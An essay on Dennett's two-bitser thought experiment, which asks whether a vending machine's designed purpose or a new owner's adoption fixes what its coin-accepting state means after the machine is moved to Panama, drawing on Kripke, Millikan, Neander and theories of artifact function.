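# Whether a machine's designed purpose fixes what its states mean, and when a new purpose takes over

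## The vending machine moved to Panama

The two-bitser is a thought experiment about meaning that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett developed in the mid-1980s. A soft-drink machine built in the United States to accept U.S. quarters is moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin that it cannot distinguish from a quarter. ("Two bits" is old American slang for twenty-five cents.) In the United States, the machine's coin-accepting state means, loosely speaking, that a U.S. quarter is in the slot. Dennett asked what the same state means in Panama, both on the first day and later on. The example is deliberately simple. Nobody thinks the machine has a mind, engineers understand how it works, and whoever tells the story can specify its entire history, so any remaining difficulty in the question does not come from missing information about the machine.

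The case grew out of a dispute in the fall of 1985, when Dennett, Jerry Fodor and some other philosophers were discussing a draft chapter of Fodor's book *Psychosemantics*. The chapter dealt with misrepresentation, which is roughly the problem of how a state can be about one thing when something else caused it. Dennett suggested starting with a very simple example, a vending machine's coin tester that accepts a slug, a worthless disc that passes for a coin. Fodor immediately replied that such cases were irrelevant because machines like that have only the meaning people give them. On this point he agreed with John Searle, a well-known critic of the idea that computers think. Dennett decided that he had found the real source of a long disagreement, and he developed the coin tester example into the story of the move to Panama.

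### Content and the possibility of error

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" to mean aboutness. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, introduce it by noting that a belief can be about icebergs, while an iceberg is not about anything. The word comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, and it covers much more than intending to do something. Beliefs, fears, headlines, maps and films all have intentionality. Their content is what they represent, and it determines what would make them correct or mistaken. Whether a belief that today is sunny is true depends on the weather, but also on the belief being about sunshine rather than, say, heat.

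A vending machine's coin tester is a simple case. When a coin passes its tests, the machine enters a physical condition called the accepting state and releases a drink. Suppose this state means "U.S. quarter here now". Then the state is correct if a quarter is in the slot, but misrepresents what is there if the machine has accepted a slug. Rejecting a legal quarter is also a fault, but it isn't misrepresentation, because the accepting state never occurs.

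Many philosophers hold that nothing can represent unless it can also misrepresent. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a mental representation that covers all cats and nothing else. For it to have that content, applying it to a dog must be an error. If no application were an error, the representation would cover whatever triggered it, including dogs, and would not be about cats. Likewise, if every object that triggered the machine's accepting state were correct just because it triggered it, the state would mean only "something that trips the mechanism", and accepting a slug could never be a mistake.

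The encyclopedia entry also separates the content of a representation from its target, the thing it is aimed at on a given occasion. If someone sees a crumpled paper blowing down the street as a slinking cat, the content is *cat*, the target is the paper, and the error is the mismatch between them. On the vending machine's first day in Panama, everyone can agree that the target is a Panamanian coin and that the physical state is the same one as before the move, so the argument is only about the content.

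One might hope that physics would draw the line between correct and mistaken acceptances. It does not. Dennett imagines slugs of a particular kind, K, that fool the tester reliably. It is then just as much a matter of physical law that K-slugs produce the accepting state as that quarters do. If K-slugs became common, the owners would presumably pay for a finer sensor, and somebody would then make a better slug. While such slugs are rare, it is cheaper to put up with them. A tester that accepts a K-slug is therefore not broken. It is working exactly as its makers expected it to work, and the acceptance is a mistake all the same. Something outside the mechanism has to make it one. (Why the state means "quarter" and not "quarter or K-slug" is an instance of what philosophers call the disjunction problem.)

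### What a function adds to an effect

According to Dennett and Haugeland, the machine is a quarter-detector because of "the shared intention of the device's designers, builders, owners, users". While the machine stays in the United States, these people all want the same thing from it, so nobody needs to ask whose intention matters most. Once it moves to Panama, the owner's purpose can conflict with the designer's.

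In other words, they want to say that the machine has a function. A function is more than an effect. A vending machine hums and warms the wall behind it, but it is there to sell drinks for quarters. A thing can also have a function that it fails to perform. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even when it is too damaged to secrete any. The philosopher Ruth Millikan uses the term "proper function" for what a thing is supposed to do, whether or not it does it or can do it. In this sense, a jammed coin tester still has the function of testing coins. Since a function sets a standard that a thing's actual behaviour may not meet, it seems like the right sort of fact to explain how an accepted coin can be a mistake.

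Where do functions come from? Larry Wright proposed an influential formula in the 1970s, which he meant to cover artifacts and organs alike. The function of X is Z if and only if:

- Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

The second condition separates a machine part's function from its side effects. The coin tester is in the machine because it accepts quarters, not because it hums. But the first condition seems to rule out malfunction, since a jammed tester no longer accepts anything, and the second lets in too much. Wright later conceded an awkward example in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current running through him prevents him from letting go. His grip is there because it lets the current through, so the formula makes conducting electricity the function of his grip. Still, the idea behind the formula is natural enough, and it shows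 why moving a machine could matter, since the tester may be there for one reason in Ohio and another in Panama City.

### Derived and original intentionality

Fodor objected that none of this bears on minds. His objection rests on a distinction that Dennett and Haugeland explain with Haugeland's examples. An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because people designed it for their own use. If someone put its text into a computer and added a system that answers typed questions, a naive user might think a person was replying. But the system would still be a tool, and its answers would get their meaning from the purposes people use it for.

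A chess computer looks more independent, but its states still have only derived intentionality, which is the meaning a thing has because of someone else's purposes. The computer has a goal, to beat its opponent, which may involve hiding its plans. Some of its internal states are about the current position on the board, and some of its processes are about ways the game might continue. These states and processes have only derived intentionality because people gave the computer its goal, for their own amusement. Fodor and Searle both hold that human thoughts have original intentionality, the meaning a thing has in its own right, and that artifacts never do.

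Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought persuasive, but "not really an argument". The dispute behind the example is whether even people have original intentionality, which Dennett denies. Both sides agree, however, that the meaning of the vending machine's accepting state is derived, whatever that state means.

Agreeing that the machine's meaning is derived does not settle what its states mean in Panama. Derived meaning has to come from someone's purposes, and we still have to decide whose. The machine's maker wanted a detector of U.S. quarters, but a later owner may want something else, or may not have thought about it. Different answers sort the accepted coins into right and wrong quite differently. It is therefore fair to ask whether anything favours one answer, even if the choice is only a manner of speaking and, as Dennett grants, there is "considerable freedom" in what to say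 about a mere machine.

### Ten years of quarters, then a quarter-balboa

In Dennett's story, an American factory builds a soft-drink machine with a device that accepts or rejects U.S. quarters, and stamps it "Model A Two-Bitser". After ten years in the United States, the machine is moved to Panama, where its job is to accept quarter-balboas, Panamanian coins worth twenty-five U.S. cents. The machine can't distinguish the two coins because it responds only to properties they share, such as weight, thickness, diameter and metal, and not to the design and lettering that let anyone tell them apart by looking.

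The quarter-balboa in Dennett's example is a real coin. A coin dealer told him that standard vending machines could not distinguish quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from U.S. quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. Published specifications support the main point. The *Código Fiscal*, Panama's national fiscal code as published by the Órgano Judicial de Panamá, gives the quarter-balboas authorised for 1980 to 1986 a diameter of 24.26 millimetres and a weight of about 5.67 grams, with a copper-nickel outer layer over a copper core. The U.S. Mint lists its quarter at the same diameter and 5.670 grams. The dealer's starting date also makes sense. The U.S. Mint's *Quarter* dates the removal of silver from the U.S. coin to 1965, and Panamá América's *Evolución de nuestra moneda* dates Panama's copper-nickel coins for general circulation from 1966.

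So the same coins, and the same slugs, put the machine into the same physical state in both countries. What changes, in Dennett's telling, is which of them count as mistakes. He gives the state two names, according to how one reads it. Read as Q, it means "U.S. quarter here now". Read as QB, it means "quarter-balboa here now". The U.S. quarter and the quarter-balboa trade places between the two readings:

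| Object in the slot | Accepting state read as Q | Accepting state read as QB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U.S. quarter | correct | mistaken |
| Quarter-balboa | mistaken | correct |
| Slug of kind K | mistaken | mistaken |

In Dennett's Panama, U.S. quarters are slugs, just as quarter-balboas are in the United States. He calls this Panama "the poor man's Twin-Earth", after Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet where the rivers hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different.

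Nothing inside the machine records any of this, so an engineer who examined it could not tell it from a machine that the Panamanian government had ordered as a quarter-balboa detector, or "q-balber". Dennett then adds a counter, which stands at 1,435,792 after the ten years. Nobody resets it for the flight, and the first Panamanian coin turns it to 1,435,793. The counter gives the machine a crude trace of its past, and Dennett asks whether this makes the old interpretation of its states the better one.

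His main question is how long a "track record" the machine must accumulate before it stops being a two-bitser and becomes a q-balber. The same question would come up if the new job didn't involve coins, for example if someone used the machine as a doorstop or a deadly weapon.

### Whether a U.S. quarter is a slug in Panama

One detail of the story does not fit the actual Panama, where U.S. quarters were already good money when Dennett was writing. Article 1171 of the fiscal code, in wording that dates from 1972, makes the U.S. dollar and its "múltiplos y divisiones" (multiples and divisions) legal tender at face value, on a par with the corresponding Panamanian money. A quarter is a division of a dollar, so the owner of a vending machine there had no obvious reason to mind receiving one.

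Other official documents support this. Panama's bank regulator, the Superintendencia de Bancos, quoted the provision in its *Circular No.35–2000* (2000) and told banks that they could not refuse U.S. dollars of any denomination. The circular responded to a scare over forged hundred-dollar bills, so it is weak evidence about small change, but it confirms that the rule was still in force. The Asamblea Nacional's *Ley No.35 de 31 de octubre de 2006* (2006) is better evidence. It authorised the government to import up to 300,000 balboas' worth of U.S. five-cent coins, or six million coins at face value, which makes sense only if people were going to spend them. The coin catalogue Numista lists the quarter-balboa as having the same specifications as the U.S. quarter and circulating alongside it.

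Dennett therefore stipulates the reversal in the table rather than reporting a fact about Panamanian commerce. This doesn't weaken his argument, which needs only a place, real or invented, where the new coin is welcome and the old one is not. But the ordinary Panamanian vending machine takes both coins, and its owner is happy with either. Even a franchise-holder who chose a two-bitser for use in Panama would probably have wanted it for both.

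### Four verdicts on the first coin

In Dennett's Panama example, a quarter-balboa drops into the slot, the machine accepts it, and the counter turns over. Is that a success or a mistake?

Accepting the quarter-balboa was a success if the accepting state already meant QB, because the state then correctly represented the coin in the slot as a quarter-balboa. If the state still meant Q, accepting the coin was a mistake, the same one the machine would have made with that coin in the United States. Dennett jokingly calls this an error of "nostalgia", as if the machine took the new coin for the old kind out of habit.

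Another possibility is that the state means nothing on this occasion, because the old purpose has lapsed and no new one has replaced it. A state without content cannot be correct or mistaken. The same would be true if a coin happened to fall through a discarded tester on a scrapheap.

Finally, there may be no fact of the matter about which reading is right, because both fit everything that is true of the machine, its owners and its past equally well. Philosophers call this indeterminacy, and Dennett allows for "a brief period of confusion or indeterminacy" when a device takes up a new role. Indeterminacy differs from the view that the state means nothing, which would make Q and QB both wrong. If the meaning is indeterminate, neither reading can be faulted in favour of the other. Indeterminacy also differs from ignorance, because no shipping record or confession from the factory would settle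 the matter.

### Four versions of the machine

Which verdict seems right depends a good deal on how the machine got to Panama and what people there do with it. Dennett's answer depends on whether someone selected it for its new job, and he illustrates this with the first two versions of the story below. This report adds the other two to test some possibilities that his versions leave out.

- The chosen machine: a new owner, such as the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise, sends the machine to Panama because it accepts quarter-balboas.
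- The misrouted machine: it arrives in Panama by mistake and accepts quarter-balboas from the first day. Later, and perhaps very soon, someone in a position to make use of it notices how useful it is and keeps it on for that purpose.
- The unnoticed machine: it arrives by mistake and accepts quarter-balboas for years, without anyone's ever deciding that it should. Staff refill it and empty the cash box as they do with every other machine on their round.
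- The mixed-coin machine: it receives both U.S. quarters and quarter-balboas, and its owner is content with either.

The first three machines are in Dennett's Panama, where only quarter-balboas go into the slot and a U.S. quarter would be unwelcome. They differ in when, if ever, someone decides to use the machine for the local coin. For the chosen machine, that decision comes before the first coin. For the misrouted machine, it comes after some coins have gone in, so the coins before and after it can be considered separately. Nobody ever makes the decision for the unnoticed machine, but it has a long history of useful work, so it is the plainest test of whether use can change a meaning without anyone deciding that it should.

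The mixed-coin machine is the case that matches the real Panama. Its owner has no use for the difference between Q and QB, because on either reading half of the good coins in the table count as errors that nobody would want corrected. A third reading, "a coin worth twenty-five cents here now", would make both coins correct and leave only the slugs as mistakes. Yet the maker never had that content in mind, and the machine that now seems to have it is physically unchanged since it left the factory as a detector of U.S. quarters.

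## Design intent as the criterion

The simplest answer to Dennett's question is that the maker's purpose fixes what the machine's accepting state means, so moving the machine doesn't change that meaning. The American factory built it to detect U.S. quarters, so the state still means Q in Panama, and accepting even the first Panamanian coin there is a mistake, just as it would have been in Ohio. On this view, only a new design can change what the state means.

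The argument for the view runs as follows:

1. An acceptance can be a mistake only if there is some standard that it fails to meet.
2. The mechanism supplies no such standard. It responds in the same way to a quarter, a good slug and a quarter-balboa.
3. The designer does supply one, by building the machine in order to detect U.S. quarters.
4. So the designer's purpose determines which acceptances are mistakes, and with that what the accepting state means.

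Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts the first two steps for vending machines, but the step about the designer is more doubtful. Even if the standard has to come from outside the machine, it might come from the owner or the customers rather than the designer, and it may change after it is first set.

### Kripke on malfunction

The best-known argument that a machine cannot supply its own standard comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who put it in a long footnote to his 1982 book on Wittgenstein and expanded it in lectures two years later. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs the argument mainly from a transcript of one of the lectures. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the theory that mental states are like the states of a computer program, which many different physical devices could run. He asked what makes it true that a device is running one program and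 not another.

A pocket calculator has limited memory and will eventually break down, so we can't say that it multiplies because it gives the product of any two numbers someone enters. Burgess describes a rival function, "nultiplication", which gives the product for inputs below some enormous number N and zero otherwise. If N is greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe, every answer the calculator gives while it is working will fit both functions. A longer record of use would not show which function it computes. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, makes this point about Kripke's similar puzzle over what a person means by "plus": there is always some number so high that the person has never calculated with it, and the sceptic can choose that one.

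To say that the calculator would give the product if nothing went wrong is to assume what it is supposed to do, which an engineer cannot determine from the wiring. According to Burgess, the most important point in Kripke's discussion is that "x is malfunctioning" does not express a physical property of x. The full statement is "x is malfunctioning if considered as an implementation of Turing program y", where a Turing program is an abstract set of computing instructions. A zero in answer to two gigantic numbers is a fault if y is multiplication but correct if y is nultiplication. Physics can perhaps settle whether the machine is malfunctioning relative to a given program, but not which program to put in for y.

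People rarely notice the gap because they know that someone designed the calculator to multiply. If an object had fallen from the sky, it would be unclear what it computes. Kripke largely took the designer's authority for granted in the case of calculators. He was mainly interested in brains, which no human designed, so a functionalist cannot appeal to a designer to say what they compute.

Everything the two-bitser did in the United States was also compatible with two specifications, "accept U.S. quarters" and "accept U.S. quarters or quarter-balboas". Accepting the first quarter-balboa in Panama is a mistake only under the first specification. The factory intended that one, and a defender of design intent holds that this intention makes the acceptance a mistake.

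### A gate that computes AND or OR

A logic gate is a more exact example. It takes two input voltages and produces one output voltage. Suppose a gate outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. Someone has to decide which voltage stands for "true" before anyone can say what logical operation the gate performs.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading 5 volts as "true" | Reading 0 volts as "true" |
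| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 and 5 | 0 | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 and 0 | 0 | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The same gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true" and OR if 0 volts means "true". In the first case, the output is true only when both inputs are true, and in the second, it is true whenever at least one input is.

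Whether the gate works properly depends on the code for reading its voltages as well as on the program it is supposed to run. If it is supposed to compute AND with 5 volts as "true", it works. If it is supposed to compute OR with 5 volts as "true", it is broken, because in the two middle rows it gives "false" although one input is true. If it is supposed to compute OR with 0 volts as "true", it also works. Burgess allows for this when he remarks that Kripke's relation needs a third term, for how one construes an object as running a program.

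The gate works under two readings, AND with 5 volts as "true" and OR with 0 volts as "true", and they agree about every possible fault. A technician therefore could not learn which operation the gate performs by watching it, but a note on the designer's circuit diagram would settle the question. The coin tester is different because Q and QB disagree about which coins are mistakes. But no test of the machine will reveal which coins it ought to accept, because the technician must decide which coins are good before running the test.

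### Replies to Kripke

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argued that, with a minor elaboration, the standard account of what it is for a physical system to compute a function escapes Kripke's criticism without becoming circular. If he is right, there can be a fact about whether a calculator multiplies that doesn't depend on its designer's intentions. But the account could at most establish which function of a coin's physical properties the two-bitser computes, and that would not decide between Q and QB.

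In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018), Jeff Buechner sides with Kripke and extends his argument to ordinary computers. He claims that it jeopardizes the standard definition of computers as physical machines for performing physical computations. In *Two New Philosophical Problems for Robo-Ethics* (2018), he considers the objection that one physical process can hardly compute two functions at once. He answers that the process may be normal operation with respect to a function F and a breakdown with respect to another function G, or the other way round, and that humans stipulate which description applies.

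The view that the designer has the last word on what a machine's states mean faces a problem, because other people can stipulate meanings too. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, accepts that whether a physical system runs a particular procedure depends on an observer's ascribing it, and is not intrinsic to the system. The designer is then one observer among many, though usually the best informed. If ascription is all that is needed, a Panamanian owner can do it as well. Kripke's argument gives good support to the claim that the tester needs an outside standard, but much less to the claim that the designer must set that standard.

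### Makers' intentions in theories of artifacts

Some philosophers have tried to explain why makers should have this authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, Karen Neander holds that a thing gains a function as soon as a designer selects it for an effect the designer believes or hopes it will have, with no need for a history. John Searle likewise traces the functions of artifacts to human purposes and calls these functions "agentive". They include "status functions", which objects have because people collectively accept them in a role, as they accept certain objects as money. Being a quarter is such a status, and a coin tester can detect it only indirectly.

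Lynne Rudder Baker states the view most directly. She holds that a "technical artifact", something that people make for a practical purpose, has its proper function essentially. Juvshik's *Function Essentialism about Artifacts* quotes her as writing that this function is "determined by the intentions of its designer and/or producer". According to Koslicki's *Artifacts* (2018), Baker counts a failure as a malfunction only if the function is physically possible to perform and a competent user is operating the thing in the conditions its makers intended. A car that stops because it is out of petrol is not malfunctioning. By the same reasoning, a two-bitser that accepts a quarter-balboa in Panama would be making an error but not malfunctioning, since the factory never intended it for a country full of quarter-balboas. The same is true of a two-bitser that accepts a well-made slug in the United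 States.

Amie Thomasson and Simon Evnine mainly ask a different question, namely what makes a thing a member of its kind. For Thomasson, something is a chair if its maker intended to make a chair, largely succeeded, and had an idea of a chair that largely matched that of earlier makers. The features that matter can be structural or aesthetic as well as functional. Evnine holds that an artifact is essentially the product of a particular act of making, and that it gets its kind from the intention behind that act. On his account, a broken chair is still a chair, and even a chair made purely for show has the function of chairs.

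These theories explain well why the machine in Panama still seems to be a two-bitser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar judgement by the psychologist Paul Bloom, that we would not reclassify flatirons as doorstops even if people now used every flatiron to hold a door open. But we can know what kind of thing the machine is without knowing what its accepting state now means. Dennett asks both when the machine stops being a two-bitser and whether its state is Q or QB. One could consistently answer that it will always be a two-bitser because of its origin, and that its state has meant QB since it arrived in Panama.

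Juvshik gives further reasons to keep such matters apart. Some artifacts, such as a doodle from a boring meeting, belong to a kind without having a function. A maker's reason for making something also need not be its function. He imagines building a chair to calm down after a quarrel with his boyfriend. The chair is still for sitting on. Similarly, the factory presumably built two-bitsers to make money, but no one would conclude that the accepting state means "profit". A defender of design intent has to identify which of the factory's purposes bears on the tester's output.

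Even that purpose may be hard to state at the right level of generality. Koslicki supposes that Alexander Graham Bell invented the telephone as a hearing aid and that later users came to think of it as a way of talking over long distances. In her story, Bell wanted something more specific than turning sound into electronic signals, a purpose that might have covered both uses. Similarly, if the two-bitser's factory had wanted to detect any coin worth twenty-five cents, accepting a quarter-balboa would have been correct from the first day, but in Dennett's story the machine was designed to detect U.S. quarters. Real engineers who had never thought about foreign coins might have had no intention precise enough to decide between these two purposes.

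### Untested prototypes and impossible devices

Design intent works best as a criterion when a machine has no history. When engineers drop a quarter into the first coin tester of a new design, they are checking whether it does what it is supposed to do, so it must already have a purpose. If it then accepts a washer, they will call that a mistake without waiting for a record of successes. Many prototypes never work at all, so neither past nor present performance can give them a function. Even Ruth Millikan, who bases most functions on a history of reproduction, derives a novel prototype's function from its maker's intention.

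Some devices, such as perpetual motion machines and amulets against evil spirits, cannot do what they are for. Beth Preston, a philosopher who writes about material culture, calls the functions of such things "phantom functions". Juvshik cites her example of the beaked masks that doctors wore against the plague in the seventeenth century because they had a false theory of how the disease spread. People kept making the masks into the nineteenth century. Their purpose is clear even though they gave no protection.

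The same seems true of meaning. Suppose an inventor builds a box with a lamp that is meant to light up when a ghost is present. Assuming there are no ghosts, the lamp never lights up in the presence of one. It is still natural to say that the lit lamp means "ghost here now" and is wrong every time. The inventor's purpose easily explains both, and it is not obvious what else about the box could. Baker's conditions add only that the box is not malfunctioning, since no ghost detector could do better.

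### The watch, the office machine and the pen

Suppose an inventor tries to build a watch, but the result does not keep time. It is heavy and flat, so it makes an excellent paperweight, and everyone who has one uses it that way. If the inventor insists that it is still a watch, should that settle what it is for? One might compare this to asking an author what a text means. If an author meant a line as praise but the words amount to an insult, explaining the intention afterwards does not change the words. Many literary critics therefore treat the author as one more reader, with useful information about how the text came to be written.

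A defender of design intent can reply that the example depends on the standard it is meant to undermine. The object is a failed watch only because it was supposed to keep time. A brick doesn't keep time either, but nobody calls it a failed watch. The object's ability to hold down paper is an extra capacity that most heavy objects share. The comparison with texts is also limited, because a coin tester's accepting state belongs to no language and so lacks the public meaning that lets a word mean something its author didn't intend. If the designer's purpose does not give that state a meaning, some other fact about the machine and the people around it must.

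This reply shows that the object keeps its original standard, but it doesn't rule out a second one. Someone who uses a clock as a paperweight can also complain that it slides off the desk, whether or not it tells the time correctly.

Things can also be useful in ways nobody planned. Sociologists, following Robert Merton, call the unintended and unrecognised benefits of a practice its latent functions. A vending machine in an office might give people from different floors a reason to meet, and the office might keep the machine because everything runs better with it there, without anyone knowing why. If this counts as a function, not every function comes from a designer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty about paths. People who keep walking the same way from the kitchen to the vegetable garden wear a path without meaning to, and it serves them as well as an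 identical path made on purpose.

One can answer that these are welcome effects rather than functions, since nobody calls a mechanic when people stop meeting at the vending machine. And even if bringing people together is a function of the machine, it gives the accepting state no new content, because the state is still about coins rather than conversations. But this answer works less well for the unnoticed machine. That machine sells drinks for quarter-balboas without anyone having planned it, and it can do so only by accepting them. If it began to reject them, the staff would find an empty cash box and somebody would call a mechanic. So people would enforce a standard that includes quarter-balboas, even though nobody has ever decided on it.

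Preston objects that a designer's intention is not enough to give a thing a proper function. On her account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, proper functions depend on a history of reproducing things because of what they do, and makers' intentions are themselves products of that history. People form the intention to make plates in cultures that already have plates. They think of putting a plate under a potted plant only where both are already familiar. Likewise, the engineers who designed the two-bitser had their purpose because coins, slot machines and customers already existed. She therefore thinks it is misleading to treat the purpose as coming first and the function as following from it.

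A defender of design intent can accept this account of where purposes come from and still hold that the engineers' purpose, once they had one, set the standard for their machine. It is harder to explain why an intention should be enough when the object is hopelessly unsuited to it. Juvshik borrows Bloom's case of someone who pushes dirt into a little pile and claims to have made a chair. Koslicki asks what would stop her from turning a pen into a thermometer just by deciding to. The pen's inability to measure temperature would not stop her on theories based on makers' intentions, because they allow that a broken thermometer is still a thermometer. The lack of physical work may not stop her either, since Evnine thinks Marcel Duchamp may have made a sculpture just by selecting a urinal for an exhibition.

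The obvious remedy is to require more than an intention. Thomasson already requires that the intention be largely successful. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, two philosophers of technology, require the designer to have a plan for using the thing, a justification for thinking that the plan will work, and a way to communicate it to users. Conditions like these exclude the pen. They may also exclude the cases that best support design intent, because a prototype that fails completely may not count as successful, and the inventor of a ghost detector has no good justification for expecting it to work. Opponents can accept this result for failed prototypes by saying that these have no function yet, but the encyclopedia entry calls the same answer much less plausible for talismans and useless medicines, which people have made in great numbers. The two-bitser passes all these tests, since its makers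 knew how to detect quarters and succeeded.

### Four machines that still mean "quarter"

If design intent is the right criterion, the accepting state means Q in all four machines. The chosen machine makes a mistake when it accepts its first quarter-balboa, even though the franchise-holder picked it to take such coins. The misrouted machine makes the same mistake before and after someone notices how useful it is. The unnoticed machine keeps making it for years, and everyone is satisfied. The mixed-coin machine is right when it accepts U.S. quarters and wrong when it accepts quarter-balboas, though its owner has no reason to care about the difference.

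These verdicts are at least definite, since nobody has to count coins or weigh one owner's wishes against another's, and no amount of later use changes what a state means. But whether a machine has made a mistake then has little to do with what anyone wants from it. Suppose the Panamanian government's physically identical q-balber stands next to the chosen machine, and a quarter-balboa goes into each. Only the q-balber is right to accept the coin, although both owners want it and a mechanic would leave both machines alone.

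The chosen machine's state would come to mean QB only when someone redesigned it. Fitting a sensor that rejected U.S. quarters and accepted quarter-balboas would clearly count as redesign. But if Duchamp could make a sculpture by selecting a urinal, perhaps the franchise-holder redesigned the two-bitser by selecting it for Panama. To maintain that accepting the first coin is a mistake, a defender of design intent has to insist that redesign requires a physical change. That requirement makes it hard to explain why the government's decision was enough to make an identical machine a quarter-balboa detector.

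## Adoption by a new owner

Dennett thinks a new owner can change what the machine's accepting state means without altering the machine. His answer about the first coin in Panama depends on whether somebody there selected the machine for its capacity to detect quarter-balboas, and he means "selected" literally. If the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise picked it for that capacity, the accepting state means QB from the start. The first acceptance is then correct, even if the franchise-holder forgot to reset the counter, because detecting quarter-balboas is what the machine is now for.

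Dennett says that if the machine reached Panama by mistake or coincidence, its first accepting state there means nothing. People who can give it a new job may soon, perhaps immediately, notice that it is useful. Once they do, its accepting states mean QB.

On this view, a decision turns a two-bitser into a q-balber, regardless of how many coins the machine has taken. The decision may come before the first coin, after the thousandth or never. Dennett credits the idea to Ruth Millikan, but Karen Neander's account of functions leads to much the same answer more directly.

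### Why a choice can work at once

In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander defends the theory that a biological trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. According to the definition Buller quotes from her, earlier traits of the same type must have produced this effect and thereby contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors. Natural selection has no foresight, so it can favour only effects that have already occurred. People can plan ahead, which is why Neander requires no such history when someone selects an artifact for an effect.

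Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, counts her among the philosophers who think a thing's function comes from the intention with which an agent designs, produces or uses it. If using a thing can give it a function, the franchise-holder can give the machine one just as the factory did. And if an untested prototype can have a function without a history, there seems to be no reason why an old machine in a new job should need one.

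But a prototype has no earlier function to lose. Neander's account explains how the two-bitser gains a function in Panama, but not why it should lose the old one. On Artiga's own theory, it probably keeps both. He holds that an artifact typically has a function when people have reproduced that type of thing partly because of the effect, and some agent with control over the thing intends it to have that effect. An effect that meets only one of these conditions is still a function, though a less central case. The factory presumably went on making two-bitsers because they detect U.S. quarters, while only the franchise-holder's intention supports the new function. Accepting a quarter-balboa would then fulfill the new function but count as a failure under the old one. Dennett's verdict follows only if we add that the current owner's purpose takes precedence when we ask what the accepting state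 means.

### From a chameleon to a coin tester

Millikan's account takes more steps because she wants to explain where intentions get their own purposes. Her rough definition in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) has two parts. Some things have a function because they are copies of earlier things that performed it. Others have what she calls a derived proper function F, because the device that produced them had F as a proper function and normally brings F about by producing things of that sort.

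The standard illustration is a chameleon, which *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery* calls Sam:

1. Chameleons have a mechanism that changes the colour of their skin. They have it today because it hid earlier chameleons from predators.
2. The mechanism does this by matching the skin to the background, so no colour is right in itself. Which colour is right depends on where the animal is sitting.
3. Sam is sitting on a particular background at a particular time. The mechanism in Sam therefore has the derived function of making Sam's skin match that background.
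4. Suppose that no chameleon has ever sat on such a background, and that Sam's skin turns a colour no chameleon has had before. The new colour still has the job of matching the background, and if it doesn't match, it is the wrong colour.

An old mechanism can give a completely new thing a function and a standard for what counts as error. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that critics overlook this when they object that Millikan's theory cannot assign functions to traits that first appear during an organism's lifetime.

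The same pattern applies to the franchise-holder:

1. People have a capacity to form intentions, and they have it because intentions led their ancestors to bring about useful results.
2. What a particular intention should bring about depends on its content, much as the right skin colour depends on the background. Millikan holds that the proper function of an explicit intention coincides with that content.
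3. The franchise-holder intends this machine to detect quarter-balboas, so her intention has the function of bringing that about.
4. The intention leads her to buy the machine, ship it and install it. The machine in its new place derives the function of detecting quarter-balboas from her intention, before anyone has put a coin in it.

The last step does not quite fit Millikan's definition, which concerns things that originated as the product of something with a function. The two-bitser originated in an American factory, and the franchise-holder only moved it. One could reply that she produced a new thing, a working coin detector in Panama City, out of an old machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar question about whether someone who brings a shell home from the beach to use as a paperweight has modified it by carrying it, or would have to wash or polish it. There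 is no obvious place to draw the line. Since Millikan calls her short definition very rough, we probably can't settle the question from its wording.

*Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) raises another objection, that biological function is not the only thing that makes people's intentions purposeful, even if we accept Millikan's derived functions. This would be a serious problem for Millikan's general theory of purpose, but it does little harm to Dennett's answer about the machine. Everyone agrees that the machine's states get their meaning from somebody's purposes, and the franchise-holder wants a quarter-balboa detector whatever explains her ability to want one.

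### The franchise-holder's plan

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas explain functions through plans instead. A use plan is a series of actions that someone can carry out with a thing in order to reach a goal, such as putting a coin in the slot, pressing a button and taking the drink. Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *Technical Functions*, combine parts of three older kinds of theory, which appeal to intentions, causal roles and evolution, and they call the result the ICE theory. Roughly, someone may ascribe a function to a thing, relative to a use plan, under three conditions:

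- Intention: she believes that the thing has a certain capacity and that this capacity helps the plan to succeed.
- Causal role: she can justify these beliefs, for example with a test or some engineering knowledge.
- Communication: the people who developed the plan chose the thing for that capacity and passed the plan on to other users.

The franchise-holder can meet all three conditions before the machine's debut. She believes that the machine accepts quarter-balboas and that she can therefore sell drinks with it. The published specifications of the two coins support her belief, and she could also try a few coins in another two-bitser. She communicates the plan by telling her staff and labeling the front of the machine to show customers which coin to use.

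Houkes and Vermaas also define "designer" broadly. For them, the telephone's designers include Alexander Graham Bell, the engineers who adapted it for general communication, and parents who use one to listen to their sleeping children. On this view, the franchise-holder can redesign the coin tester without physically changing it.

Their conditions rule out some decisions that Neander would accept. If the franchise-holder picks the machine because she dreamed that it would take quarter-balboas, her belief is unjustified, so she can't properly ascribe the function, even if the dream turns out to be right. If she has good evidence but tells nobody, she doesn't meet the communication condition until she puts up the label or instructs her staff. It seems odd that the meaning of the first coin depends on whether the label was already there. But a private thought is a rather weak basis for a standard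 that customers and mechanics are supposed to follow.

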